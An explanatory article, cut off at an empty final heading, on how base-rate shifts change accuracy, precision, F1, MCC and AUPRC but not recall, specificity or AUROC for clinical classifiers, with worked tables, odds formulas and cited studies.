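# Reporting per-class precision and recall for clinical classifiers when base rates change

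## What a clinical classifier's test results are made of

A clinical classifier is a computer program that sorts patients, or items from their records such as scans and doctors' notes, into classes. In the simplest case, it separates patients who have a certain condition (the positive class) from those who do not (the negative class). Developers train the program on cases whose true class they know, test it on other such cases, and report the results as percentages, including accuracy, precision and recall. Hospitals and regulators use those percentages to predict how the classifier will perform on new patients.

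That forecast depends on how common the condition is. The base rate, which clinicians usually call prevalence, is the share of cases in a set that truly have the condition. It often differs between the developers' data and the patients the classifier is later used on. This difference, called a base-rate shift, changes several of the usual percentages even if the classifier handles sick and healthy patients exactly as before.

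### From a patient's data to a call

Most classifiers first compute a score. In *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that gives each slice of a prostate scan a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score points towards cancer. The classifier then calls a case positive if its score is above a decision threshold and negative if it is below. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, give the example of a score of 0.6, which is a positive call at a threshold of 0.5 and a negative one at 0.7.

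Choosing the threshold is a clinical decision. Klontzas and colleagues favor a high threshold when a false alarm could send a patient to brain surgery, and a low one when the aim is to rule a disease out. Some products on the European market do not let the hospital change the threshold. A score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of disease only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 60 of every 100 patients with that score have the disease.

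Researchers check the classifier's calls against a separate reference standard, which the usual calculations treat as free of error. In the prostate study, this standard came from biopsies and from two radiologists who marked the slices on which a cancer was visible. The results also depend on what the researchers count as a case. Hao and colleagues counted 2,303 slices from 410 patients, so their percentages describe slices and don't show how many patients the network would have diagnosed correctly.

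Comparing each call with the truth gives four counts. A true positive is a sick patient whom the classifier calls positive, and a false negative is a sick patient whom it misses. A false positive is a healthy patient whom it calls positive (healthy here means only free of the condition in question), and a true negative is a healthy patient whom it calls negative. Take a test on 1,000 patients, half of whom have the condition:

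| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called positive | 450 true positives | 50 false positives | 500 |
| Called negative | 50 false negatives | 450 true negatives | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Changing the threshold moves patients between the rows of this table, but not between columns. If a hospital lowers the threshold, some sick patients change from false negatives to true positives, and some healthy patients change from true negatives to false positives. Each threshold has its own four counts, so a published percentage based on those counts applies only to that threshold.

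### Accuracy, precision and recall

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. In the example it is (450 + 450) / 1,000, or 90%. Rebrova and Gusev (2022), in *Sample Size Calculation for Clinical Trials of Medical Decision Support Systems*, advise against using it because they consider it too general to help a doctor. They also note that some authors use the word for the average of sensitivity and specificity, which most others call balanced accuracy.

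Recall and precision look at one class at a time. Recall starts from the truth: of the cases that belong to a class, what share did the classifier assign to it? Precision starts from the call: of the cases that the classifier assigned to a class, what share belong there? Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, needed both for six classes, since their classifiers sort doctors' notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six diagnostic categories. For any class *c* they write

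Precision(*c*) = TP(*c*) / (TP(*c*) + FP(*c*)) and Recall(*c*) = TP(*c*) / (TP(*c*) + FN(*c*)),

where TP(*c*) counts the notes of class *c* that the classifier puts in class *c*, FP(*c*) the notes from other classes that it puts there, and FN(*c*) the notes of class *c* that it puts elsewhere.

With only two classes, the same formulas work for the negative class after swapping positives and negatives in the counts. A healthy patient whom the classifier calls healthy is a true negative in the table above but a true positive for the negative class. A sick patient whom it calls healthy is a false negative in the table but a false positive for the negative class. Clinicians have long called the negative class's precision "negative predictive value" and its recall "specificity".

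| Quantity | Calculation | Clinical name | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the positive class | TP / (TP + FN) | Sensitivity | 450 / 500 = 90% |
| Recall of the negative class | TN / (TN + FP) | Specificity | 450 / 500 = 90% |
| Precision of the positive class | TP / (TP + FP) | Positive predictive value | 450 / 500 = 90% |
| Precision of the negative class | TN / (TN + FN) | Negative predictive value | 450 / 500 = 90% |

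Clinicians and machine-learning authors thus have names for the same four quantities, but they report different ones. *Comparing traditional natural language processing and large language models*, an evaluation of programs that classify mental health status from text, notes that standard machine-learning metrics typically leave out specificity and negative predictive value. A paper that gives precision and recall for only the positive class omits both, while one that gives them for each class reports all four quantities, whatever names it uses. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, lists all four as examples of suitable metrics in its draft guidance on devices that contain AI, along with the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

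The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, which here is 50 of 500 healthy patients, or 10%. It is easy to confuse with the share of positive calls that are wrong, which is one minus precision. That share is also 10% here, but only because the example has equal numbers of healthy and sick patients.

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of a class's precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. The macro-F1 is the average of the F1-scores for all classes, weighted equally. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It requires no threshold, so it can't be calculated from the four counts alone.

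Every percentage in the running example is 90%, but real results are rarely so uniform. A more typical set comes from RARE25, a contest to find early cancerous growth (neoplasia) on images of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes the eleven entries. A team from the University of York tested its classifier on a fifth of the public images, which it had set aside, and reported an accuracy of 97.25%, with a precision of 77.78% and a recall of 65.62% for neoplasia. Those figures fit 21 true positives, 11 false negatives, 6 false positives and 581 true negatives, so the classifier missed about a third of the abnormal images. Its specificity was 99% and its negative predictive value 98%. The accuracy mostly reflected performance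 on normal images, because they made up most of the set. A program that called every image normal would have had an accuracy of 94.8%.

### Why base rates differ between development and use

Researchers often set the base rate themselves. According to Klontzas and colleagues, in studies that companies submit for regulatory approval, about half the cases commonly have the condition, mainly because a lower share would require very large samples. To find 500 patients with a condition that affects one person in a hundred, a study that enrolls people as they come needs about 50,000. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images, accepts that a trial under actual clinical conditions may be impractical when prevalence is very low.

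The usual solution is to collect positive and negative cases separately, for example by searching pathology reports for confirmed cancers and then adding normal examinations. Statisticians call this case-control sampling. It produces an enriched test set, which has a larger share of positive cases than the intended patients have. The researchers choose that share, so it does not reflect how common the disease is. An earlier public collection of Barrett's images, from 2015, had 100 with neoplasia and 100 without.

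Developers also balance their training data. Rebrova and Gusev observe that they often do this deliberately because it produces models with better-looking test results.

Base rates also differ for reasons outside the study. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) names season and geography. If a hospital tests an influenza classifier in January, the base rate will be different in July, and the base rate for a tuberculosis classifier will differ between countries.

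Referral may matter most for a tool that moves between levels of care. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that hospital patients are typically sicker than other people or have already passed through a filter such as a general practitioner's referral. Unequal access to care also affects who appears in the data. The prostate study included patients who had already had a prostate MRI and whose diagnosis had been settled by a biopsy or at least six months of follow-up. Of these 410 patients, 267 (65%) had cancer. The share would be far smaller if a general practitioner ran the same classifier on every older man who came in.

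Referral rarely changes only the base rate. If general practitioners refer advanced cases and keep mild ones, the sick patients in a specialist clinic are also easier to recognize. A label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes while the cases within each class look the same as before. Base-rate calculations are exact for a label shift and only approximate for other changes.

### Training set, test set and intended patients

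A classifier has at least three base rates, one each in training, testing and clinical use, and in RARE25 all three differed. Neoplasia appeared in 158 of the 3,095 training images (5%) and in 3,232 of the 26,408 test images (12%). In routine surveillance, the organizers expected about one abnormal image for every hundred normal ones. They describe the test images as reflecting the low prevalence of real practice, which is hard to reconcile with 12%, but they also repeated the evaluation on random samples from the test set with the expected ratio of 1 to 100.

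The training base rate influences the classifier itself. A classifier trained on many positive cases tends to give everyone higher scores, so more patients, sick and healthy alike, pass an unchanged threshold. Demortier (2016), in *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix*, demonstrated this with flight delays instead of diseases. He raised the share of delayed flights in the training data from 40% to 50% by dropping punctual ones, and tested each classifier on data with 30% delays. Recall rose from 16% to 73% and specificity fell from 96% to 57%. The AUROC hardly moved from 0.72, so the classifier ranked the flights about as well as before, but the threshold cut the ranking at a different place. This suggests that a model trained on balanced data may still work, at least where a new threshold can make up for the change in scores, although Rebrova and Gusev predict that such a model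 is almost certain to fail in practice.

Changing the base rate of a test set can change a classifier's reported results without changing its ability to tell the classes apart. When Demortier kept the training data fixed and raised the share of delayed flights in the test data from 20% to 60%, recall stayed between 45% and 50% and specificity between 78% and 82%, but accuracy dropped from 73% to 61%. Accuracy fell because the test contained more delayed flights, which the classifier got wrong more often than the others.

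The precision doctors will see depends on the base rate among the intended patients. The winning RARE25 entry, with its threshold set to catch 90% of the abnormal images, had a precision of 32% on the full test set and 3.5% at the ratio of abnormal to normal images expected in practice. In the running example, positive precision also falls below 90% when a smaller share of patients is sick, while recall does not change.

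### Acceptance ratio and flag rate

Some classifiers answer only the cases that meet a certainty threshold and pass the rest to a clinician. The acceptance ratio is the share of cases the classifier answers itself, and researchers can report it overall or separately for patients who truly have the condition and those who do not. Hao and colleagues ran their network fifty times on each slice, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and accepted the result only if the fifty scores agreed closely enough. They accepted 1,861 of 2,303 slices, an acceptance ratio of 80.8%. Ali and colleagues, who call this ratio coverage, accepted 72.3% of 5,000 records. One of their six categories is "Unknown", for notes with too little evidence. A note in that category counts as accepted, because it has still received an answer, unless the system also sends it for review.

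The flag rate is the share of all cases that the classifier calls positive, (TP + FP) / all cases. Demortier calls it the queue rate, and *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) calls it the overall positive rate. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of ways to define fair treatment by an algorithm, calls it the "predicted acceptance rate". That name is confusing for a clinical classifier, but it makes sense in hiring, where a positive call means that the applicant gets the job. In the survey's example, an algorithm hires four of seven men and two of five women, so the acceptance rates are 57% and 40%.

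In a clinic, the two meanings of "acceptance rate" can give very different values. The classifier in the running example calls 500 of 1,000 patients positive and refers none to a clinician for a decision, so its flag rate is 50% and its acceptance ratio is 100%. When a paper reports an "acceptance rate" without defining it, readers can tell which one it means from the numerator. A flag rate counts only positive calls, while an acceptance ratio also counts the negative calls that the system did not refer to a clinician.

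## Theory: how accuracy, precision and recall respond to a new base rate

We can calculate how label shift changes a classifier's results with a few lines of algebra, as long as the hospital keeps the developers' decision threshold. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe label shift causally: the population determines how many people have the disease, and the disease determines the findings. They think this fits many clinical settings, but not those where the patient's features precede the outcome, as in predicting the time to a future event.

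With the threshold fixed, a label shift does not change recall or specificity. Recall is calculated only from sick patients and specificity only from healthy ones, so changing the proportion of sick patients affects neither.

### Deriving the other percentages

Let π be the base rate, *r* the recall of the positive class and *s* the specificity. Sick patients make up a share π of everyone, and the classifier calls a share *r* of them positive, so true positives make up π*r* of all patients. The same reasoning fills the rest of the table:

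| Share of all patients | Has the condition | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Called positive | π*r* | (1 − π)(1 − *s*) |
| Called negative | π(1 − *r*) | (1 − π)*s* |

Accuracy is the sum of the two correct cells:

accuracy = π*r* + (1 − π)*s*.

Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, use the same equation, in which accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the base rate. The two have equal weight at a base rate of 50%, but specificity has 95% of the weight at a base rate of 5%.

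Precision and negative predictive value each use one row of the table:

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)(1 − *s*))

negative predictive value = (1 − π)*s* / ((1 − π)*s* + π(1 − *r*)).

The denominator of the precision formula is the flag rate. As the condition becomes rarer, true positives approach zero but false positives do not, so precision falls towards zero unless the classifier produces no false positives. Negative predictive value rises towards 100%.

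Now take the running example, with a recall and specificity of 90%, to a clinic where 5% of patients have the condition:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called positive | 45 true positives | 95 false positives | 140 |
| Called negative | 5 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The classifier still finds nine in ten sick patients and clears nine in ten healthy ones. Its accuracy is (45 + 855) / 1,000, or 90%, as before. But precision has dropped from 90% to 45 / 140, or 32%, so about two of every three positive results are false. Negative predictive value has risen from 90% to 855 / 860, or 99.4%.

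Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by how common each class is, so it stays the same here only because the two are equal. For a stricter classifier with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%, lowering the base rate from 50% to 5% raises accuracy from 87.5% to 94.3% but lowers precision from 94% to 46%. As in Demortier's test on flight delays, accuracy moves towards the recall of the class that has become more common. A classifier with higher recall than specificity would lose accuracy instead. Flores and colleagues therefore warn that comparing accuracies measured at different base rates generally makes no sense.

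A program that called everyone negative would have an accuracy of 95% in this clinic, higher than either classifier. Its accuracy is always 1 − π, and a little rearranging shows when a real classifier does better:

π*r* > (1 − π)(1 − *s*).

To be more accurate than a program that calls everyone negative, a classifier must produce more true positives than false positives, which is the same as a precision above 50%. The running example meets this requirement only at base rates above 10%, and the stricter classifier only above about 6%. A classifier that fails it can still be useful, because the program that calls everyone negative finds no sick patients. Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare condition because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

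The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen made this argument in 1955, in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores*. They warned that a psychological test may separate two groups well and still cause more errors than assuming that everyone belongs to the larger group. In 1966 Thomas Vecchio applied the reasoning to medical tests in *Predictive Value of a Single Diagnostic Test in Unselected Populations*. Medical journals still had the problem in 1995, when *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decision-making* noted that most diseases are rarer in clinical practice than in study populations and called for published accuracy and predictive values to be standardized for prevalence.

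### The same result in odds

The formula for precision becomes simpler in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing precision by one minus precision cancels the denominators and leaves

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × *r* / (1 − *s*).

The left side is the odds that a patient with a positive call is sick. The first factor on the right is the odds before the test, which depend only on the patients. The second is the positive likelihood ratio, which under label shift depends only on the classifier and its threshold. In the running example, this ratio is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. At a base rate of 50%, the odds are 1 before the test and 9 after a positive call, which gives a precision of 90%. At a base rate of 5%, the odds rise from 1/19 to 9/19, which gives a precision of 32%.

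A negative call likewise multiplies the odds of disease by the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − *r*) / *s*. In the running example this ratio is 1/9, which reduces the odds from 1/19 to 1/171. The remaining risk of disease is 0.6%, which is one minus the negative predictive value.

The odds form also shows what it would take to restore precision. To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 5%, a classifier needs a likelihood ratio of 171. With recall still at 90%, its specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.5%. Raising recall to 100% while specificity stayed at 90% would increase precision only from 32% to 34%.

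A classifier with a very high likelihood ratio can still have low precision when positive cases are rare. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) recommends plotting precision against the base rate, with the base rate on a logarithmic scale. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical classifier with 60% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and therefore a likelihood ratio of 600. Its precision is 86% when one case in 100 is positive, 38% at one in 1,000 and 6% at one in 10,000.

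*Class Likelihood Ratios to measure classification performance*, an example in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, simulates how the positive likelihood ratio stays nearly constant when the base rate changes. The simulation trains a classifier on balanced artificial data, then tests it on six populations of 10,000 with base rates from 20% to 90%. The ratio is 4.5 at the lowest base rate and 4.2 at the highest. The small drift probably comes from the data generator, which by default gives about 1% of cases a random label. The resulting mislabeled cases make up a larger share of whichever class is smaller.

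Estimates of the ratio vary much more in small samples. In another scikit-learn example, with 300 cases, about a tenth of them positive, the estimate averaged 9.4 over ten test portions with a standard deviation of 10.5. Label shift leaves the true ratio constant, but a study with few positive cases may estimate it badly.

### More than two classes

With several classes, precision depends on which classes the classifier confuses. Let π(*k*) be the base rate of class *k*, and let *q*(*c* | *k*) be the share of class *k* cases that the classifier puts in class *c*. The recall of class *c* is then *q*(*c* | *c*), and

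precision(*c*) = π(*c*) *q*(*c* | *c*) / Σ π(*k*) *q*(*c* | *k*),

where the sum runs over all classes *k*, including *c* itself. Accuracy is the sum of π(*k*) *q*(*k* | *k*), so it is again an average of the recalls weighted by base rates.

The formula implies that the precision of a class can change even when its base rate stays the same. Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia, heart failure and neither. It gives the label "pneumonia" to 90% of pneumonia cases, 20% of heart failure cases and 1% of the rest. In a clinic where 10% of patients have pneumonia and 10% have heart failure, the precision for pneumonia is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.02 + 0.008), or 76%. On a ward where 10% have pneumonia but 40% have heart failure, it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.08 + 0.005), or 51%.

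A researcher who merged heart failure and "neither" into a single negative class would find that specificity had also fallen, from 97% to 91%, although the classifier's error rates within each of the three groups are unchanged. The two-class formula works only if the mix of cases inside the negative class stays the same. For a multi-class system, readers therefore need the full table of true classes against assigned classes, because a list of recalls does not show which classes the misclassified cases were assigned to.

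### Which metrics depend on the base rate

Any metric that researchers can calculate from recall and specificity alone is independent of the base rate. Balanced accuracy is one example, and the geometric mean of recall and specificity (G-mean) is another. A metric that combines counts from both columns of the table usually depends on the base rate. With *f* for the flag rate, the F1-score for the positive class is

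F1 = 2π*r* / (π + *f*).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true class and the classifier's call when both are coded as 0 or 1. In the same notation it is

MCC = (*r* + *s* − 1) × √(π(1 − π) / (*f*(1 − *f*))).

The first factor is constant, but the square root changes with the base rate. For the two classifiers above, the results are:

| Metric | Depends on base rate? | Running example, 50% | Running example, 5% | Stricter classifier, 50% | Stricter classifier, 5% |
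|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | No | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| G-mean | No | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | No | 9 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Accuracy | Yes, unless *r* = *s* | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.943 |
| Precision | Yes | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Negative predictive value | Yes | 0.90 | 0.994 | 0.83 | 0.989 |
| F1-score | Yes | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
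| MCC | Yes | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Neither depends on the base rate, so the curve and the area under it (AUROC) stay the same when the base rate changes. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and it drops as the condition becomes rarer.

Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, showed that the size of this drop in precision is predictable. He trained a classifier on artificial data and drew its precision-recall curve for a test set of 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases. He used that curve to predict the curve for only 500 positives, and his prediction closely matched the curve he then measured.

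### Stable metrics and false alarms

A metric that doesn't change with the base rate is useful for comparing studies, but it can stay high even when there are more false alarms than a clinic can handle. If the classifier in the running example screened 10,000 people of whom 50 were sick, it would find 45 of them and raise 995 false alarms, yet its balanced accuracy would still be 90%.

Those 995 false alarms come from only 10% of the 9,950 healthy people, but they make up 96% of the positive calls a doctor has to follow up.

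One of the RARE25 entries that Jaspers and colleagues describe came from a Japanese team, which reported an AUROC of 0.83 during the contest's development phase but a precision of only 1.5% with the threshold set to catch 90% of abnormal images. At the contest's ratio of one abnormal image to 100 normal ones, that precision implies the classifier flagged about 59% of the normal images. On the full dataset, the team reported an AUROC of 0.82 and a precision of 16.3%. The higher base rate probably accounts for most of the improvement in precision. With the same false-positive rate, precision would be 13% at the base rate of the contest's full validation set and 18% at that of its full test set.

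Some researchers have tried to make precision independent of the base rate. For a classifier of genetic mutations, *Improved pathogenicity prediction for rare human missense variants* converts each measured precision into the value expected at a base rate of 50%. This "balanced precision" allows comparisons between test sets without discarding any data. In the running example it is 90% whether the condition affects half the patients or one in a thousand, so it has the same drawback as balanced accuracy. The share of a clinic's alarms that will be false depends on the base rate, so no number that is independent of the base rate can be used on its own to predict it.

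### When the better classifier changes

A change in base rate can also reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1-score. For example, if classifier A has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and classifier B has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 97%, A scores higher at a base rate of 50%, with 0.93 to B's 0.87. At a base rate of 5%, B scores higher, with 0.68 to A's 0.49. Their scores are equal at a base rate of about 26%.

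The counts explain the reversal. Among 2,000 patients, half of them sick, A finds 150 more sick patients than B and raises 70 more false alarms. If only 100 of the 2,000 are sick, A finds 15 more and raises 133 more false alarms. Each additional detection then comes with almost nine additional false alarms, up from about half of one. Whether nine is too many depends on the disease and on what happens after an alarm. It may be acceptable if the follow-up is a second look at an image, but not if it is surgery. The F1-score reflects neither factor, so B's higher score at 5% does not settle which classifier a hospital should buy.

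Brabec and colleagues showed the same reversal by plotting two classifiers' F1-scores against the base rate. They also found it in the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is more surprising because the area covers all thresholds. They point out that researchers could exploit this by choosing a base rate at which their own method scores higher, and recommend publishing the whole graph instead of one score.

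However, if A had both higher recall and higher specificity than B, its F1-score would be higher at every base rate. Similarly, if one classifier's ROC curve lies entirely above another's, its precision-recall curve is also higher at every base rate. The AUPRC ranking can therefore reverse only if the ROC curves cross or touch.

### The dispute over ROC and precision-recall areas

Researchers disagree about whether to report the AUROC or the AUPRC when positive cases are rare. A classifier that ranks patients at random has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rate. Its AUPRC equals the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.30 is poor if 30% of patients are sick but strong if 1% are. Many papers report average precision, which closely approximates the AUPRC and is the mean of the precision values calculated with the threshold set at each positive case's score.

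Those who favor the AUPRC argue that the AUROC makes classifiers look better than they are. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compared the two plots on simulated and published results and concluded that precision-recall plots are more informative for imbalanced data. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the AUROC because even a small false-positive rate can produce many false positives when negatives are common. It measures the recall a classifier can reach while keeping the share of false alarms below a limit, rather than using the AUPRC.

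Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the AUROC is not inflated. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on sets of 10,000 cases, with 50%, 10% or 1% positive, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC was the same at all three base rates, while its AUPRC changed drastically. For another simulated classifier, the same point on the ROC curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 with 10% positives and 0.39 with 1%. In their view, the ROC curve describes the classifier, while the precision-recall curve describes the classifier on one dataset. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) agrees that the AUPRC is usually lower than the AUROC because it measures something else, and adds that how rare a condition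 is should not be confused with how harmful it is to miss it.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. For a threshold *t*, let FPR(*t*) be the false-positive rate and *F*(*t*) the flag rate. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(*t*) / *F*(*t*),

where both averages use the scores of the positive cases as thresholds. Dividing by the flag rate gives errors near the top of the ranking more weight, because few patients score above a high threshold.

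For example, a classifier might rank ten patients from highest to lowest score, with the two sick patients second and fourth. Its AUROC is then 0.81 and its average precision is 0.50. Swapping the first and second patients raises the AUROC to 0.875, as does swapping the third and fourth. But the first swap raises average precision to 0.75, while the second raises it only to 0.58. McDermott and colleagues proved that, in general, correcting any pair in which a healthy patient ranks just above a sick one raises the AUROC by the same amount, but raises the AUPRC more when the pair's scores are higher.

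They conclude that the choice between the AUPRC and the AUROC should depend on how people will use the classifier, not on how rare the condition is. They recommend the AUPRC when false positives are expensive, for example when picking a few molecules for costly experiments. They recommend the AUROC for early cancer screening, because the cancers a program would miss have low scores.

They also warn that selecting models by AUPRC can be unfair to groups with a lower base rate. If a condition is much more common in one group of patients than in another, the highest scores mostly belong to that group, and so do the improvements that raise the AUPRC most. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by AUPRC favored the group with the higher base rate, and in one version the AUROC for the other group fell. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker, with mixed results where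 the groups had similar base rates.

The belief that the AUPRC is better for imbalanced data is nonetheless widespread. McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most frequent citation was a 2006 paper in which Davis and Goadrich argued that precision-recall *curves* can be more informative, but not that the area under them is a better metric.

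*Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) compares metrics on credit-card fraud, yeast proteins and ozone levels, with positive shares between 0.17% and 2.9%. It argues that the AUROC can hide important differences between classifiers when one kind of error is worse than the other. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* proposes a different standard metric, but the MCC depends on the base rate. In the table above, it falls from 0.80 to 0.50 for an unchanged classifier.

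The critics are right that the full AUROC includes thresholds no clinic would use. Two classifiers can have the same area even if one is much better at low false-positive rates, which matter most when a condition is rare. As an alternative to the AUPRC, Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to a chosen limit and still does not depend on the base rate. They compared two programs that predict which parts of an antibody bind to its target. The full AUROCs differed by 0.02 (0.89 and 0.87), while the partial AUROCs for false-positive rates up to 10% differed by 0.07.

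The AUROC is independent of the base rate only if new negative cases resemble the old ones. When Richardson and colleagues added only very easy negatives to the antibody data, the AUROC rose and the AUPRC did not change. A developer could similarly raise a published AUROC by adding obviously healthy volunteers to a test set.

Correcting the AUPRC for the base rate has proved difficult. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the score of a random classifier, dividing by it and rescaling the result, but the corrected values still changed with the base rate. In 2015 Flach and Kull proposed replacing precision and recall with transformed versions, precision gain and recall gain. Williams showed that precision gain, which equals 1 − (1 − *s*) / *r*, does not depend on the base rate, but that recall gain does. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for evaluating models, includes the area under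 the resulting curve, but its developers found a problem with the original method of calculating that area and added a version that covers only part of the curve.

Some clinical researchers report the areas under both the ROC curve (AUROC) and the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses the AUROC to compare complications that differ in frequency, and average precision to show how many of the highest-scoring patients develop them. An AUPRC is hard to interpret without the share of positive cases in the test set, and Brabec and colleagues ask authors to always report that share alongside it.

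## Theory: recalculating results and thresholds for a new base rate

If label shift holds and a hospital knows its own base rate, it can predict a classifier's precision without a new study, using the recall and specificity that the developers measured on old test cases. It can also correct the classifier's probabilities and choose a better threshold. A hospital that does not know its base rate may be able to estimate it from the classifier's output on unlabeled patients, but that estimate can be poor when the condition is rare.

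### Projecting results from an old test set

The simplest projection puts the old recall and specificity into the precision formula with the new base rate, as in the running example, where precision fell from 90% to 32%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how large the error can be without this step. It describes one non-medical detector applied to three datasets with base rates of 100%, 82% and 10.5%. Precision averaged 95.5% on the first two and was 18.3% on the third, where the formula predicted 17.7%. That prediction used the recall measured on the third dataset itself, so it confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about whether recall carries over between datasets.

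Reweighting the test cases gives the same answer. If π₀ is the old base rate and π the new one, each positive case counts as π/π₀ cases and each negative case as (1 − π)/(1 − π₀). When the base rate falls from 50% to 5%, each positive case counts as 0.1 and each negative case as 1.9. The 450 true positives become 45 and the 50 false positives become 95, so precision is again 32%.

Reweighting also works for metrics that have no simple formula, such as the AUPRC. With several classes, each class *k* needs its own weight, π(*k*)/π₀(*k*). *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) proves that specificity depends on the mix of the other classes, so a single weight for all of them is not enough.

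Case-control studies always need one of these calculations. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (Zhong, Hartman and Zhang, 2026), a guide by employees of a diagnostics company to designing validation studies, notes that predictive values in case-control studies have to be calculated from sensitivity, specificity and an outside figure for prevalence.

Neither method can test whether label shift is a fair assumption. As Flores and colleagues point out, reweighting by class always produces a perfect label shift because it leaves the cases within each class unchanged. If the new hospital's patients have milder disease, the reweighted results will be wrong, and the error can't be detected from those results.

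### Correcting the predicted probabilities

A classifier trained on balanced data gives probabilities that are right for a population in which half the patients are sick. To correct them, multiply the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

A probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. When the base rate falls from 50% to 5%, the correction multiplies the odds by 1/19, giving odds of 9/19 and a probability of 0.32. For more than two classes, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its original one, π(*k*)/π₀(*k*), and then rescale the results to sum to 1.

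The two-class correction adds the same constant, here −2.94, to every patient's log odds. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) instead finds the constant from a small labeled pilot sample, choosing the value that makes the average corrected probability equal the share of pilot patients who had the outcome. For an outcome such as death within two years, the hospital would have to wait two years for those labels or use old records.

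The correction assumes that the probabilities were well calibrated for the old base rate, which is often untrue of neural networks. Godau and colleagues therefore recalibrate and correct in one step. They use old labeled cases, weighted by the ratio of new to old base rates, to learn one shared scaling factor and a constant for each class. They argue that temperature scaling, the most popular recalibration method, cannot correct for a change in base rate because it learns only the scaling factor.

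With two classes, the correction keeps patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. But it does change who crosses a fixed threshold. At a base rate of 5%, a corrected probability exceeds 0.5 only if the original exceeded 0.95. How many patients lie between those values depends on the classifier. Suppose that the log odds in the running example follow bell curves of equal width for sick and healthy patients. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 then gives these results:

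| At a base rate of 5% | Original probabilities | Corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 55% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99.2% |
| Precision | 32% | 79% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 97% |
| Sick patients found, per 1,000 patients | 45 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| False alarms, per 1,000 patients | 95 | 7 |

Anyone who corrects the probabilities therefore needs to measure recall and specificity again before projecting precision. The developers can do this without new patients by applying the corrected probabilities to their old test set. A hospital can restore the original classifications by lowering the threshold on the corrected probabilities to 0.05.

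If a system keeps correcting itself as the base rate changes, its recall will also change. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* warns that recall and base rate can then rise and fall together, even though the formula for recall does not include the base rate.

### Estimating the new base rate

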